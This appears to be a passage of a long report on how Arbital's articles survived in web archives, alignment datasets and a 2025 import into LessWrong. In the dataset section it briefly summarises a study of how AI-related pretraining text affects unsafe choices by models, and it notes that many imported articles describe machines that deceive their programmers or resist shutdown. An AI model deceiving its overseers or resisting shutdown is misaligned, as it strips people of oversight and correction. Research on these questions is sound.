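| obormot.net mirror | Article text, comments, authors, dates, original addresses, and indexes by likes and by editor | Earlier versions of articles, working tables of contents, separate notes, hidden sections, and the text of some claims |
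| GreaterWrong viewer | Article text, one-line descriptions, the tree of parent and child pages, and Arbital's codes in at least some addresses | Tabs for lenses, claims, and many smaller parts of Arbital's interface |

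## Web archives, datasets and second publications

Arbital's text also survives in copies made for purposes other than rescuing the site. Web archives save pages automatically, some website owners save the pages they link to, and machine-learning researchers collect text in bulk. A few authors also published the same articles elsewhere. These sources are probably all less complete than emmab's scrape, but several are independent of it, so they may contain articles or versions it missed.

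### How the Wayback Machine saves a page

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, runs the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. By October 2025 it held more than a trillion pages and over 99 petabytes of data, according to the encyclopedia article *Wayback Machine*.

To make a capture, a program called a crawler requests an address, as a browser would, and stores the server's reply with the date. It also requests the images, style sheets and scripts that the page uses, and stores each under its own address. When a reader opens the capture, the Wayback Machine sends the stored files, with their links changed to point to other captures. The reader's browser then rebuilds the page from these files, a process archivists call replay.

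Web crawlers work well when the server's first reply contains the article. Arbital's server first sent a nearly empty frame, which a script in the page then filled in. A crawler that did not run the script would have stored only the frame, and one that did might have stopped before the slow page finished loading.

Even a complete capture can fail at replay, because the archived program requests its data again and the archive must match that request to something it has stored. If the request includes the current time, for example, it will differ from the original and the archive may find no match.

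Other sites have had both kinds of failure. In the comments on *Welcome to the new forum*, which announced a new version of the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader described an archived post from November 2018 that "briefly shows up" before an error message replaces it. The capture must have contained the text, since it appeared. Most likely the forum's JavaScript program ran in the reader's browser, could not reach its server, and replaced the post with the error. Turning off JavaScript would probably keep the post on the screen, but it would not help with an empty Arbital frame, which contains no text.

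The websites that Obsidian, a maker of note-taking software, hosts for its customers are a closer comparison. In *Publish*, a request on Obsidian's forum for pages that work without JavaScript, the company replied that it did not block the Internet Archive and thought the Archive's crawler could not run its pages and then save them. A user also posted a more detailed explanation, that the crawler stores only an empty container, but it came from a chatbot and so adds little to the company's guess.

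Discourse, a widely used forum program, had similar trouble. In *Make Discourse play nice with the Wayback Machine*, a user reported that an archived post showed a message saying the page did not exist or was private. The print version of the same post displayed correctly, presumably because it did not need a program to assemble it. Offering a plain version of each page can therefore make a site easier to archive.

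### What the archives probably hold of Arbital

Nobody appears to have published an account of how well web archives captured arbital.com. The site's design suggests that many captures contain only the page frame, without the article text. Its slow server added to the problem, because a crawler may give up on a slow page or save an error instead. Some captures may still work, since crawlers have changed over the years and people can also submit pages by hand.

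If one capture of an article is blank, a capture from another date may be complete. Web archives also file captures by address, so an article missing under its alias may be saved under its ID.

*Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* describes a method that could be used to check the whole site. It uses the archive's index to list every capture whose address starts with given text. The newsletter lists shared ChatGPT conversations as its example, but the same request would work for Arbital. The index also gives each stored file's length and a fingerprint calculated from its contents. If hundreds of different articles had the same fingerprint, the crawler had almost certainly saved the same empty frame each time. The list would also show whether the crawler had stored any of Arbital's data files, which could contain the text even if the pages do not display it.

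Archive.today, a separate service, uses a method better suited to a site like Arbital. According to Archive Team, a group of volunteer archivists, the service opens each page in a browser that runs JavaScript and saves the result as a static page, along with a screenshot. It accepts pages of up to 50 MB, far larger than an Arbital article. Because the saved page doesn't include the scripts, they can't later replace the text with an error. But each lens would require a separate capture. The service also archives pages mainly on request, and an article would be there only if somebody had submitted it.

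Captures of the volunteer copies may be more useful than captures of arbital.com. In *Why is lesswrong blocking wget and curl scrape*, a discussion of downloading LessWrong to read offline, one reply recommended GreaterWrong because its pages are more static and "ought to snapshot better in general". The same should apply to GreaterWrong's Arbital viewer, and even more to the plain pages at obormot.net. If both copies went offline, their captures could still be readable, but would have the same gaps as emmab's scrape.

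The Internet Archive also stores ordinary files, which avoid the problem of replay. Every year until 2020, the CIA published a zip file of the whole site for its *World Factbook*, a reference work on the countries of the world, and the Internet Archive kept these files. After the CIA closed the *Factbook* and redirected visitors to an announcement of the closure, the programmer Simon Willison downloaded the 384 MB zip file of the 2020 edition, unpacked it and put it online as a browsable site. Arbital's nearest equivalent is the file that emmab made independently of the site.

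### Copies that websites keep of their own links

Some authors save their own copies of the pages they cite instead of relying on a public archive. Gwern, who took part in the 2024 discussion of Arbital's future, recommends in *Archiving URLs* that authors assume none of their links will survive. An author can easily save one page by submitting it to the Internet Archive, printing it to a PDF or using a browser extension. But remembering to do this each time was impractical for Gwern, who visits and links to many pages and wanted a more systematic method.

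Part of that method is finding broken links quickly. A program called linkchecker tests the site's links once a month and lists the ones that fail. *Archiving URLs* explains that an author who learns of a failure early can still look for the page in archives or in search engines' temporary copies.

This test could easily miss a failure at Arbital. Gwern's settings give a server 35 seconds to reply, and linkchecker does not wait for a browser to assemble the page. If Arbital's server sent the empty frame in time, the link would pass even if the article never appeared. Saving pages from a site built like this while they still work is safer than waiting for linkchecker to report a broken link.

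Gwern.net has saved web pages with SingleFile, a tool that packs a page and its images into one HTML file. SingleFile runs inside a browser, so it can save an article after the browser has assembled it. The reader has to download the whole file at once, which is awkward for very large pages. *Gwtar* describes Gwern's solution, a single file from which the browser fetches images or sound only when it needs them. The format relies on long-standing features of browsers and servers, so a future host can treat it as an ordinary web page. Arbital's articles are mostly text and would rarely need this format.

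Gwern's website has a full copy of Andreev's postmortem, but it is unclear whether it also has copies of arbital.com articles. A collection like this contains what one author cited, so it would preserve a few Arbital pages at best. Its advantage is that each copy dates from around the time of the citation and shows roughly what the author had read. Most people would find the copies only by following a link from one of Gwern's essays.

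### Datasets that contain Arbital text

Machine-learning researchers have copied far more of Arbital. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered about 54 million words of text to map the field and help newcomers find their way around it. They included 223 articles from Arbital, compared with 227 from LessWrong's own wiki and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers.

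The researchers used only the Alignment Forum and research preprints to divide the field into five subfields, so Arbital did not affect that result. Arbital's articles were part of the material for tools they hoped to build. They had already made prototypes of a program that summarised long articles and a search engine that matched texts by meaning.

It is unclear how Kirchner and colleagues obtained the Arbital articles. They wrote that they used the "export option" on the wikis, which is hard to reconcile with Patrick Stevens being refused a data dump. That sentence describes three wikis, so it may be accurate for the other two and only loosely true of Arbital. The team could also have used emmab's files, which had been public for almost three years, but their paper does not mention the files.

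The paper has circulated under two titles, so a reader who searches for one may not find the other. The title on its abstract page is *Researching Alignment Research* (2022).

Volunteers at StampyAI, who also run the question-and-answer site AI Safety Info, later took over the dataset and revised it. Their description, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 documents, each with a title, authors, full text, web address and date. Users can load documents from one source without the rest. The dataset also has an alias field, which probably comes from Arbital, but no fields for requisites or lenses, so an article's text is easier to analyse than its place in the site.

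StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* keeps the Arbital articles in a single 3.72 MB file. The Alignment Forum file is more than twenty times as large. StampyAI does not give a page count for Arbital, but the file probably contains more articles than the 223 in the 2022 version. If there were only 223, they would average almost 17,000 characters each, which seems long for a site with so many brief definitions.

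It includes mathematics as well as alignment. One entry, "Operator", is a short article on functions such as addition that take values from a set and produce a new value. Its formulas are still in LaTeX, and each link is a full arbital.com address ending in an ID code.

Such a file is useful for counting how often a term appears in Arbital's articles, finding every article that mentions it, or recovering the text of a page that has disappeared. It is a poor way to read Arbital, because Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models and data where StampyAI stores the file, shows only a notice that it is too large to display. The articles have no pages of their own there, so a reader who searches the web for one by name won't find this copy. People are more likely to encounter the text through software, such as a chatbot that searches the dataset for relevant passages before answering a question.

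The licence could also mislead users. StampyAI labels the dataset with the MIT licence, but that label can't remove the conditions of Arbital's CC BY-SA licence. The author and address fields at least make it easy to give credit.

Other developers have reused the Arbital file in a collection that labels documents as related or unrelated to AI alignment, apparently to help filter the related ones out of training data. It labels "Operator" as unrelated. In its own description, StampyAI warns anyone training a language model that LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk.

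Some evidence suggests that this kind of text affects models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models that differed only in how much text about AI they were trained on, then had each choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of imagined situations. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for a model trained on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and 9% for one trained on ordinary web text plus invented accounts of AI systems behaving well.

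Arbital is too small for its inclusion in training data to matter much by itself, though a developer might want to leave out Yudkowsky's articles because many of them describe machines that deceive their programmers or resist being switched off. The StampyAI file contains around a million tokens, the units in which developers measure text, at about four characters per token. Tice and colleagues trained each model on more than 500 billion tokens, and added about five billion tokens of invented text to produce their largest effect.

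### Articles that also appeared elsewhere

For a few articles, the safest copy is one that the author published on another site. One example is "The Rocket Alignment Problem", in which Yudkowsky imagines people discussing space travel the way they discuss AI. MIRI published it on its website in October 2018. It is also in the index of the obormot.net mirror, so it was on Arbital by June 2019. The Arbital version is probably older than MIRI's, because Yudkowsky did most of his writing for Arbital by 2017.

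Kirchner and colleagues cite the essay as a source for the term "alignment problem" and date it to 2018 because they cite MIRI's version. Someone tracing the history of the term would need the Arbital page, whose creation date should be in emmab's data. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky changed the text before MIRI published it.

Paul Christiano published his posts on his Medium blog before they appeared on Arbital. Many are also on the Alignment Forum, so a reader may find three versions of the same post. Medium is the best place to look for the original wording, although Christiano could have corrected any of the three without changing the others. The Arbital copies may have material the originals lack, such as readers' comments or links to Yudkowsky's articles on the same concepts. Nate Soares's reposts from his own blog may differ from the originals in the same ways.

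Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction was also a LessWrong post, so it would have survived even if emmab's second scrape had missed it too. His Arbital guide to Bayes' rule had no such backup. It was a new work with several paths for different readers, so his older guide could not replace it.

No published comparison shows how closely these versions match. Somebody could make one fairly easily by stripping the markup from emmab's raw JSON and running a diff against the other versions. Small changes in wording would matter little to most readers, but a missing section or a revised argument could matter to someone who cited the Arbital version.

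The articles also published elsewhere are mostly essays and dialogues that make sense on their own. Yudkowsky had less reason to republish his short pages on single concepts, which relied on links to one another.

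## How the pages were moved into LessWrong

The LessWrong team announced the import shortly after midnight UTC on 20 February 2025. RobertM, a developer and administrator of the site since July 2022, signed the announcement with jimrandomh, Ben Pace and Ruby. The team had to rebuild part of Arbital's software as well as convert its text, because LessWrong would let people edit the articles, comment on them and vote, while the volunteer copies only displayed them.

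### The decision to import

If arbital.com had been repaired, someone would still have had to maintain a second website running on ageing software. LessWrong already had paid developers, working user accounts, a search engine and a wiki. Once the articles were moved there, its team would maintain them as part of maintaining its own site.

The team also wanted more people to read the articles. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* says that most of them had fewer readers than their quality deserved, perhaps because Arbital never became popular. Repairing Arbital would not have changed that, since few people visited the site even when it worked. One person who replied to the announcement had wondered for about two years why Arbital was a separate site.

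The team set out to bring over what it called "a decent chunk" of Arbital's features, although a plain copy would have been much less work and GreaterWrong already had one. It knew roughly what a wiki import involved because it had earlier moved more than five hundred pages from LessWrong's old wiki to the main site, which took dozens of hours of manual cleanup after the automatic part was finished.

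*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says that the team worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public content, but not how they divided the work. Arbital's database also held a good deal that the public never saw. According to Arbital's help page for editors, the software saved a copy every five seconds while somebody was writing, and authors could keep as many snapshots of an unfinished page as they liked. The team presumably left these drafts behind, along with the pages of private groups, which protected people who had never meant to publish them. But some authors may have lost access to their own drafts, since nobody could log in to arbital.com any more.

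The team does not seem to have filtered the public pages by subject. LessWrong now hosts Arbital's instructions for an editor that LessWrong does not use and an announcement from Arbital's attempt to become a platform for online debate.

### The redesign some weeks earlier

LessWrong's wiki grew out of its tags, the labels that group posts by subject. Each tag has a page where users can describe the subject, with the posts listed below. The team redesigned these pages a few weeks before the import, "to shake out any bugs (and to see how many people complained)". The new pages resembled LessWrong's posts, except that their table of contents was always visible, while a post's appeared only when the reader moved the pointer over it.

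Releasing the design before the imported pages was sensible because the team could more easily tell which of them caused any fault. Readers who disliked the new layout could also complain about it separately.

LessWrong already had some pages that were not tags, mostly from its old wiki, but ordinary users could not create them. The team decided that most Arbital pages belonged in this category, since a page such as "Rescuing the utility function" explains an idea and would be an odd label for a group of posts. The team also let all users create such pages.

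### Converting the pages

The team's announcement describes what readers would see but not how the conversion worked. Some of that can be worked out from the imported pages and from LessWrong's public code, ForumMagnum, which also runs the Effective Altruism Forum. A software package for requesting data from the two forums provides another clue. Docs.rs' *lesspub-schema 1.0.0* describes the package as a partial schema, meaning an incomplete list of the kinds of record the forums use and the fields in each. Docs.rs' *List of all items* names those fields. The names show what LessWrong can store but not what the import put there, so several of the steps below are inferences.

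**Source data.** The team most likely worked from Arbital's database, not from a scrape. It had MIRI's cooperation, and it specified that the import covered public content, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only the public website. The schema does contain a request that takes an Arbital alias and returns a title and some HTML. This request more likely belongs to an older feature that showed previews of links to arbital.com than to the import, because a one-time import does not need a permanent public request. In that case, the schema's "ArbitalCaches" would have stored those previews.

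Arbital stored its articles in Markdown with its own additions. ForumMagnum's default editor, CKEditor 5, works with formatted text and HTML, so the team had to convert the articles before people could open and edit them there. The result is better than emmab's in at least one place, the announcement about online discussion. On the obormot.net mirror, the raw markup of a long note interrupts the sentence about good habits of debate. LessWrong's copy marks notes with small numbers and collects them at the end, which makes the sentence readable again.

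The same conversion also had to preserve formulas, and some may have been lost in it. When a reader complained that part of LessWrong's page on the orthogonality thesis made no sense, somebody traced the problem to a revision copied from Arbital that was missing some of its LaTeX. It is unclear whether the 2025 import caused this or somebody had copied the text by hand before then. The orthogonality thesis needs little mathematics, so readers can easily miss a gap there, but the same fault in an article on group theory could remove the definition that the rest of the page depends on.

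Imported pages keep their original dates. The Alignment Forum, which runs on the same software as LessWrong, lists alexei and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the editors of Arbital's page "More about Arbital" and 16 July 2016 as the date of its last update. Andreev appears as AlexeiAndreev in Arbital's own data but uses the name alexei on LessWrong, so the import must have matched at least some Arbital authors to their LessWrong accounts. It is less clear how the import credited writers who had no LessWrong account.

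**Edit history.** Arbital kept every published version of a page. Its page about itself was on its 33rd edit when emmab scraped it. LessWrong identifies a page's contributors from its saved revisions, so the two names on "More about Arbital" suggest that the import brought over earlier revisions, or at least the record of who made them. The team did not mention old revisions in its announcement, but it did expand the history page, which now lists changes to lenses, summaries and page settings as well as the main text.

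These records make it awkward to find an author's work. LessWrong's user pages listed wiki contributions but showed each edit separately, so thirty revisions to one article would fill thirty lines. When a reader asked for a list of the articles a given user had contributed to, a member of the team agreed that people would obviously want one and said it did not exist yet.

At least some of the old comments were moved to LessWrong. Its copy of a page of feature requests still has a discussion in which one reader asks for deeper nesting of replies, another prefers the simple two-level system, and a member of Arbital's team promises to improve comments next. Arbital also let readers attach a comment to a selected passage, but the team that moved the pages did not say whether those comments stayed attached to their passages. For new responses, LessWrong added inline reacts, small symbols that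 readers can attach to a few words of a wiki page.

Adding a comment was confusing at first. One reader wanted to dispute part of Yudkowsky's article on whether instrumental goals are as tractable as terminal ones. Pressing the comment button hid the article and showed an invitation to discuss the "wikitag" and propose changes. A team member replied that wiki comments should be less prominent than comments on posts, because more of them go out of date, but agreed that the wording focused too much on proposing changes.

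LessWrong identifies a wiki page by a slug, a readable name in its address, whereas Arbital used a permanent ID and a changeable alias. The import therefore had to match every ID in the text to a new slug, or the links between articles would have broken. The schema includes a field for a page's old slugs, presumably so that LessWrong can find a page after someone renames it. Links from other websites still pointed to arbital.com, and the team planned to redirect them later.

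### What happened to each feature

The team rebuilt five of Arbital's features so that people could use them anywhere on LessWrong's wiki. It brought over the rest only to preserve the structure of the imported pages.

| Arbital feature | Form on LessWrong | Available for new pages |
|---|---|---|
| Lenses | Tabs on a wiki page, each with its own text and likes | Yes |
| Summaries | Previews shown over links, with titled tabs if there are several | Yes |
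| Redlinks | Red links to wiki pages that nobody has written | Yes |
| Likes | Public likes for pages and lenses | Yes |
| Claims | LessWrong's former prediction questions, restored | Yes |
| Guides and paths | Limited read-only form | No |
| Prerequisites | Limited read-only form | No |
| Page speeds | Limited read-only form | No |
| Relationships, such as parents and children | Limited read-only form | No |

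Lenses needed the largest change to how LessWrong stored wiki pages, because one subject could now have several full texts. Docs.rs lists a record type called MultiDocument, with fields for a tab's title and subtitle, its position, its contributors, its score and the page it belongs to. A MultiDocument can also belong to a lens, probably because the team used the type for summaries too. If so, each lens can have its own hover text, as on Arbital. Authors create a lens from a menu at the top of the page. One reader found the menu empty on the day of the announcement, but it worked later.

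Redlinks were simpler, because an author only has to link to a wiki address that has no page yet.

LessWrong restored Arbital's claims by reviving one of its own old features. The forum once let authors put prediction questions in their posts through a connection to Ought, a nonprofit that ran a forecasting tool called Elicit. When Ought closed the connection, LessWrong imported the existing questions and froze them. The team considered these questions almost identical to Arbital's claims, so it reopened them, keeping the name "Elicit questions" in the schema.

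Elicit's questions may suit fewer purposes than Arbital's did. An Elicit question has fields for its resolution and the deadline for it, which suit a prediction about a fact. But Arbital also asked readers how much they approved of a proposal, and no later event can settle that. The team did not say what became of those votes. Before LessWrong had any predictions, Habryka considered adding Arbital's probability boxes to the forum. He liked them, but he worried that numbers seldom help with philosophical or mathematical problems, where progress more often comes from proofs or better concepts. Another user valued the boxes because they showed who was willing to endorse a claim.

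Arbital's prerequisites survive as records linking one page to another. According to Docs.rs, an imported page can list its parents and children, what it requires and teaches, and pages that are faster, slower, more technical or less technical. The last four let a reader who found an article too slow or too difficult switch to another on the same subject. Each link also has a level and is marked as strong or not. These probably record how well a reader needs to know the required concept and how much the page depends on it.

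This is most of the information that Arbital's software used to build a reading path, so a programmer could in principle write a new path generator for the imported pages without anyone re-entering the connections. But authors cannot add prerequisites to new pages, so the collection of connections cannot grow. The schema is consistent with this, because it has inputs for creating posts and tags but none for creating a connection. However, the schema is incomplete, so the team's statement is better evidence.

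Freezing these features was a reasonable way to save work. Prerequisites are useful only when many pages have them, and Arbital had struggled to find people to write even the pages themselves. A lens, summary or redlink is useful as soon as someone adds it to a single page.

### How likes order the pages

Before the import, LessWrong users voted on individual revisions of a wiki page. The team had hoped this would reward good edits, but wrote that it had not quite worked and would not have helped readers judge a page even if it had. Someone might deserve a vote for correcting one sentence of a poor article, but that vote would not help the next reader judge the article as a whole.

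The new likes apply to a whole page or lens, and anyone can see who liked what, as on Arbital. A like on Arbital earned the author karma, but a like on these LessWrong pages doesn't affect anyone's karma. Each like counts as much as the user's strong vote, which is worth more for users with more karma, so a page's score is not the number of people who liked it.

LessWrong's Concepts page, the main index of its wiki, lists pages from the highest score to the lowest. The software gives each page the highest score that any of its lenses has received. In the team's example, Page A has a score of 30 and one of its lenses has 50, while Page B has 40. Page A comes first because the software uses the lens's score of 50.

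If only the main text counted, Page B would win by 40 to 30. An average would tie the pages at 40. A sum would favour Page A, but would also let a page rank higher by collecting many mediocre lenses. With the highest score, one good explanation is enough to raise a page and a failed new lens cannot lower it, so authors have no reason to keep others from adding lenses to a successful page.

The drawback is that a reader may follow a link placed high in the index and arrive at a weaker text. On "More about Arbital", for example, the first tab, "Main", has a score of 4, but the index ranks the page by its second tab, "Wikipedia", which has a score of 12.

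A reader of the announcement objected to the ordering for a different reason. The Concepts page now mixed articles with tags, and a tag can be useful without a good article. "Rationality Quotes" had 136 tagged posts but a score of zero, so it took many clicks to reach. The reader suggested ranking pages by (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is the score and t is the number of tagged posts. "Rationality Quotes" would get 10 × 146, or 1,460, and an article with no tagged posts would need a score of 136 to equal it. The reader admitted that the formula would be opaque.

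A team member preferred to leave the order to people's judgement, since anyone who thought "Rationality Quotes" should rank higher could like it. The same person said that much of the existing score came from two team members, one of them Ben Pace, who had gone through the pages. The order in those first days therefore mostly reflected their taste.

It also suggests that Arbital's old likes counted for little on LessWrong or were not transferred. Arbital's page about itself had 25 likes from named users, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Ben Pace. The team did not say whether it had transferred them.

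### Faults that readers found

The clearest conversion fault was in the article on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them. A reader who found errors in the text guessed that the author might have written "terminal object" as a link followed by an "s", and that the import might have changed the phrase back to the singular. This is plausible because an Arbital link could contain an alias and the words to display, or the software could take the words from the linked page. A converter that handled either case wrongly would print the linked page's title even when the sentence needed a different form.

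If the guess is right, the same fault probably affects other articles, especially mathematical ones, because they link to technical terms in nearly every sentence. The result would usually be a missing plural, which readers can fill in without noticing. Someone could look for more cases by comparing LessWrong's text with the Markdown in emmab's JSON files.

A LessWrong user also noticed that imported tags did not appear in search when somebody tried to add them to a post, unless a person had edited the tag's page since the import. Even adding a space at the end of a paragraph fixed this. The likely explanation is that LessWrong updates its search index when somebody saves a page, and that the import wrote the pages to the database without that step. The fault does not show on the page itself, so the team would not have found it by checking the pages one by one.

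Readers of the companion post with the reading list reported three more problems. The link to the article on pivotal acts was broken, and the team fixed it. In the version LessWrong emailed, every link to an article failed because the post was a copy of a wiki page whose links left out the name of the website. A browser on LessWrong fills in the missing name, but an email program cannot, and it treated the "w" at the start of each link as the name of a site. A reader with an Android phone found that the first sixteen entries in the list slid sideways. A team member could not reproduce this, and the reader replied that something similar happened in a narrow browser window.

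These three faults affected the post that introduced the imported articles, not the articles themselves. That may have mattered more on the first day, because subscribers who read the post by email could not open any of the pages it recommended.

### The argument about lenses

The team's announcement describes lenses as "Opinionated tabs!" When a reader asked what they were for, a member of the team answered that the central problem of any wiki is deciding which edits to accept. Experts who read about their own subject on Wikipedia often think they could write a much better page. But they don't bother, because they know that rewriting a page takes a lot of work and that the person who wrote the old one is attached to it and will probably argue for restoring it.

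With a lens, the expert can instead put the new text in its own tab, leaving the old author's work as it was, and readers can choose between them. The software sorts lenses by likes, so a better version can eventually take the original's place. The same person added that wiki pages often read as if a committee had written them, and that lenses would leave more room for individual authors.

On the "More about Arbital" page, the "Main" tab comes first with 4 likes, followed by five other tabs in descending order from 12 likes to 2. On this page, at least, likes alone had not moved the most popular text to the first position.

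Gwern had already doubted in 2024 that a wiki with several versions of each page could attract enough editors, and had named Arbital among the failures. The successful wikis described in *Proposal* have one shared text and a small group in charge of it, such as the few devoted fans who write most of a television series wiki or the moderators who edit a Reddit community's wiki. Gwern objected to having multiple versions, but also thought that working on an unsigned account of somebody else's idea was not very rewarding. Gwern had stopped editing the English Wikipedia partly out of sadness at seeing other editors remove quotations and amusing details.

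Gwern and the LessWrong team agreed about what discourages writers, and their remedies are similar. Gwern's signed entries would have appeared below the shared text on the same page. Readers' votes could have affected the order of the entries, but the scores would have been hidden. If an entry became generally accepted, somebody could have copied it into the shared text, where everyone could edit it. LessWrong puts each version, or lens, behind a tab and shows its score. Readers would have come across a dissenting entry on Gwern's page by scrolling down, but on LessWrong they have to open its tab. Public scores help them choose which lens to open, but also give the first successful lens an advantage over later ones.

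The main disagreement is about whether enough people would take part. Sorting by likes works only if several people write lenses for the same subject and many more read and compare them. The team member who defended lenses acknowledged this in a footnote, which ranked the problem of edits below the question of whether anyone cares about the wiki. LessWrong was better placed than Arbital because it had an active forum and its users already wrote tag pages. But if two people supplied much of the early score, the competition between lenses had hardly begun. Arbital's failure does not settle whether sorting by likes can work either, because Arbital had too few writers for one page per subject, let alone rival ones.

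Readers also argued about the word "lens", though one was just glad to have tabs. One thought a lens was a particular person's view of a subject, such as Yudkowsky's, and suggested "perspective". Another remembered lenses as treatments for different audiences, such as machine-learning programmers, decision theorists and ordinary readers. A third pointed out that the second had called them "versions", apparently without noticing, and thought this made "version" a good candidate, though perhaps too common a word to sound like a technical term. A fourth found "lens" disorienting because it suggested a different display of the same data, while the tabs contained different texts.

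The first two readers were both right about Arbital. Andreev had defined lenses as tabs that explain the same concept "from different perspectives or with a different set of requisites". But Arbital's guidance ruled out a lens whose only purpose was to disagree with the page's conclusions, and the defence of lenses on LessWrong was mainly about authors who think the existing page is wrong or badly written. A tab for beginners can stay beside the original indefinitely because the two have different readers. When two tabs for the same readers disagree, those readers need some way to decide which to believe, and a like shows only that somebody thought a text was good.

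## How the imported articles are selected and edited

Arbital's articles had no set reading order, and the program that once worked out a path for each reader was not carried over to LessWrong. The LessWrong team's main substitute is *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, a reading list published alongside the import announcement. On LessWrong, a sequence is a series of texts to read in order. The list is a wiki page that people can revise, and the team also posted a fixed copy so that people would see it.

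### The reading list

The team chose about twenty pages that it found engaging and valuable, then ordered them by its own taste and by feedback from paid test readers who reviewed its choices. It wanted the most appealing pages near the top, as long as someone reading from the beginning would not miss any major prerequisites. The team did not say how many readers it paid or what feedback they gave. Because the readers reviewed choices the team had already made, they probably had little chance to add a good article that it had overlooked.

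The finished list has 38 numbered entries in two tiers of nineteen. The team describes the first tier as "a good reading experience". Most of it is about alignment, including "AI safety mindset", "Orthogonality Thesis" and "Mindcrime", which is about artificial minds that might suffer. It ends with the guide to Bayes' rule, a related page on scientific virtues, and an economics FAQ for machine-learning professionals who worry about unemployment. The second tier contains pages that the team rates as highly but considers harder or of narrower interest. It starts with mathematics pages, including "Uncountability" and "Category theory", followed by more technical alignment articles such as "Utility indifference".

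The order does not always meet the team's own standard. "Epistemic and instrumental efficiency" works well just before "Corporations vs. superintelligences", which applies the idea to an example. But "Hard problem of corrigibility" is fifth and "Corrigibility" is fifteenth, so readers reach the difficult special case ten entries before the general article. The list also omits an Arbital prerequisite, "Paperclip maximizer", which a line above Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* on the Alignment Forum still gives as required reading. This omission does little harm, because Yudkowsky explains the paperclip example from scratch.

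Despite the title, some of the articles are probably not by Yudkowsky, since other people wrote much of Arbital's mathematics. Still, the selection heavily favours his work. In the introduction, the team calls Soares's guide to logarithms likely some of the best mathematical teaching material online, but the selection doesn't include it. None of the titles seems to come from Christiano's blog either. The team warns in a footnote that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the selection or its order, so the list is not evidence of which articles Yudkowsky himself thinks matter most.

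The team wrote new one-line descriptions for some entries. In at least one, they note that people would now call a "context disaster" misgeneralization, meaning that an AI's good behaviour in training does not carry over to its later use. This lets newcomers connect the article to recent research and leaves the article itself unchanged.

The team also singles out "pivotal act" as a term that people misunderstand. Raemon, who works on LessWrong, had complained about this in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. The definition had been on Arbital since 2015, but Raemon began hearing the term only in 2020, and thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the article. Its place on the list may help, but only for people who use the list. In June 2026, LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* tag page, which collects posts on the subject, was still a stub. It appears to be separate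 from the imported article, so someone who clicks the tag may find no definition.

The wiki version has hardly changed. An August 2026 copy of the LessWrong page has the same 38 entries and still lists "Advanced agent properties" twice, as numbers 13 and 24, with different descriptions.

### Other ways in

For everything else, the team directs readers to the links inside the articles and to the Concepts page, where a special link highlights the pages from Arbital. The Concepts page sorts pages by likes, which helps people browse but doesn't show them what order to read the pages in. In the replies to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, one reader noted that many pages had no category and that ordinary users could not assign one. The same reader was tired of pressing "load more" and wanted a button that loaded everything.

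GreaterWrong lists LessWrong's tags alphabetically, with the number of posts under each. The list is quicker for someone who already knows a concept's name but much less useful to a beginner, who might start with the "AI" tag and find 20,017 posts. Most imported articles are not tags, so many are presumably missing from the list.

The tree of alignment pages that LessWrong imported from Arbital is the closest thing to a complete map. The LessWrong team removed some of the duplicates and added the articles on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. This was sensible, because Arbital's main page on AI alignment advises newcomers to learn some decision theory and probability theory first. The tree still has repetitions, as GreaterWrong's does, and it includes pages unsuitable for beginners, such as a "playpen" page and a page on who works full-time in "value alignment theory",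 an older name for the field. It suits a reader who has finished an article from the list and wants to see what Arbital had on related subjects.

Readers can also open the imported pages on the Alignment Forum and on GreaterWrong. The text is the same, but the credits under the title differ, and neither site's credits are enough for an accurate citation. The Alignment Forum's line for the orthogonality article is "Edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al.", followed by the date of the last update, 20 February 2025. Another user made that update, but a reader could easily conclude that Yudkowsky did. GreaterWrong shows only the latest editor. Its copy of LessWrong's *Corrigibility* credits only Mateusz Bagiński, who added 131 characters to a long article that other people had written.

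### Who may change an article

Under LessWrong's general rules for tags, anyone can edit a tag's description, but the LessWrong team settles disputes and has the final say over the wording. The team encourages contributors to write more or less as they would speak, because their audience is narrower than Wikipedia's and they have less need to make every sentence defensible. These rules were designed for short texts that introduce a group of posts, but many of Arbital's articles are long essays.

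The team welcomed edits to imported stubs, redlinks and unfinished pages, but announced "a substantially higher bar" for changes to good Arbital articles, especially those in a single author's voice. Anyone who wants to rewrite one of these articles can add a lens instead.

The team did not define the bar or say who would apply it. It evidently did not lock the pages, since users were editing two of the best-known articles on the day of the announcement. Most likely, users can change what they like and the team reverses edits it considers harmful, if somebody notices them. One reader asked for an easily found feed of recent changes, arguing that any community of editors would gather there.

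Two other replies to the announcement show why the team might have wanted a compromise. One reader was grateful that the import would make "some important history" easier to reach. Another wanted LessWrong to go much further and turn the Sequences, Yudkowsky's earlier essays on rationality, into wiki pages as well. This reader thought the Sequences were too important to the site for an author to have a veto over corrections.

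Arbital's main page on AI alignment shows why it is hard to serve both newcomers and historians. According to the page, no good introductory article or survey of the field exists, and a newcomer should try Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The page also contains an invitation to explore "this Arbital domain", although its readers are now on LessWrong. Newcomers would be better off with a current recommendation, but historians would want the old one because it records what people in the field thought was available at the time. If an editor replaced it, historians would find the original only if they knew to look in the page's history. A dated note beside the original would serve both groups, though it would add some clutter.

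Fixing typos and broken formulas causes no such conflict, and neither does finishing a stub. The higher bar protects essays in which it matters who wrote each sentence. It is harder to apply to an article that mixes essay and notes, such as "Corrigibility".

### What editors have changed

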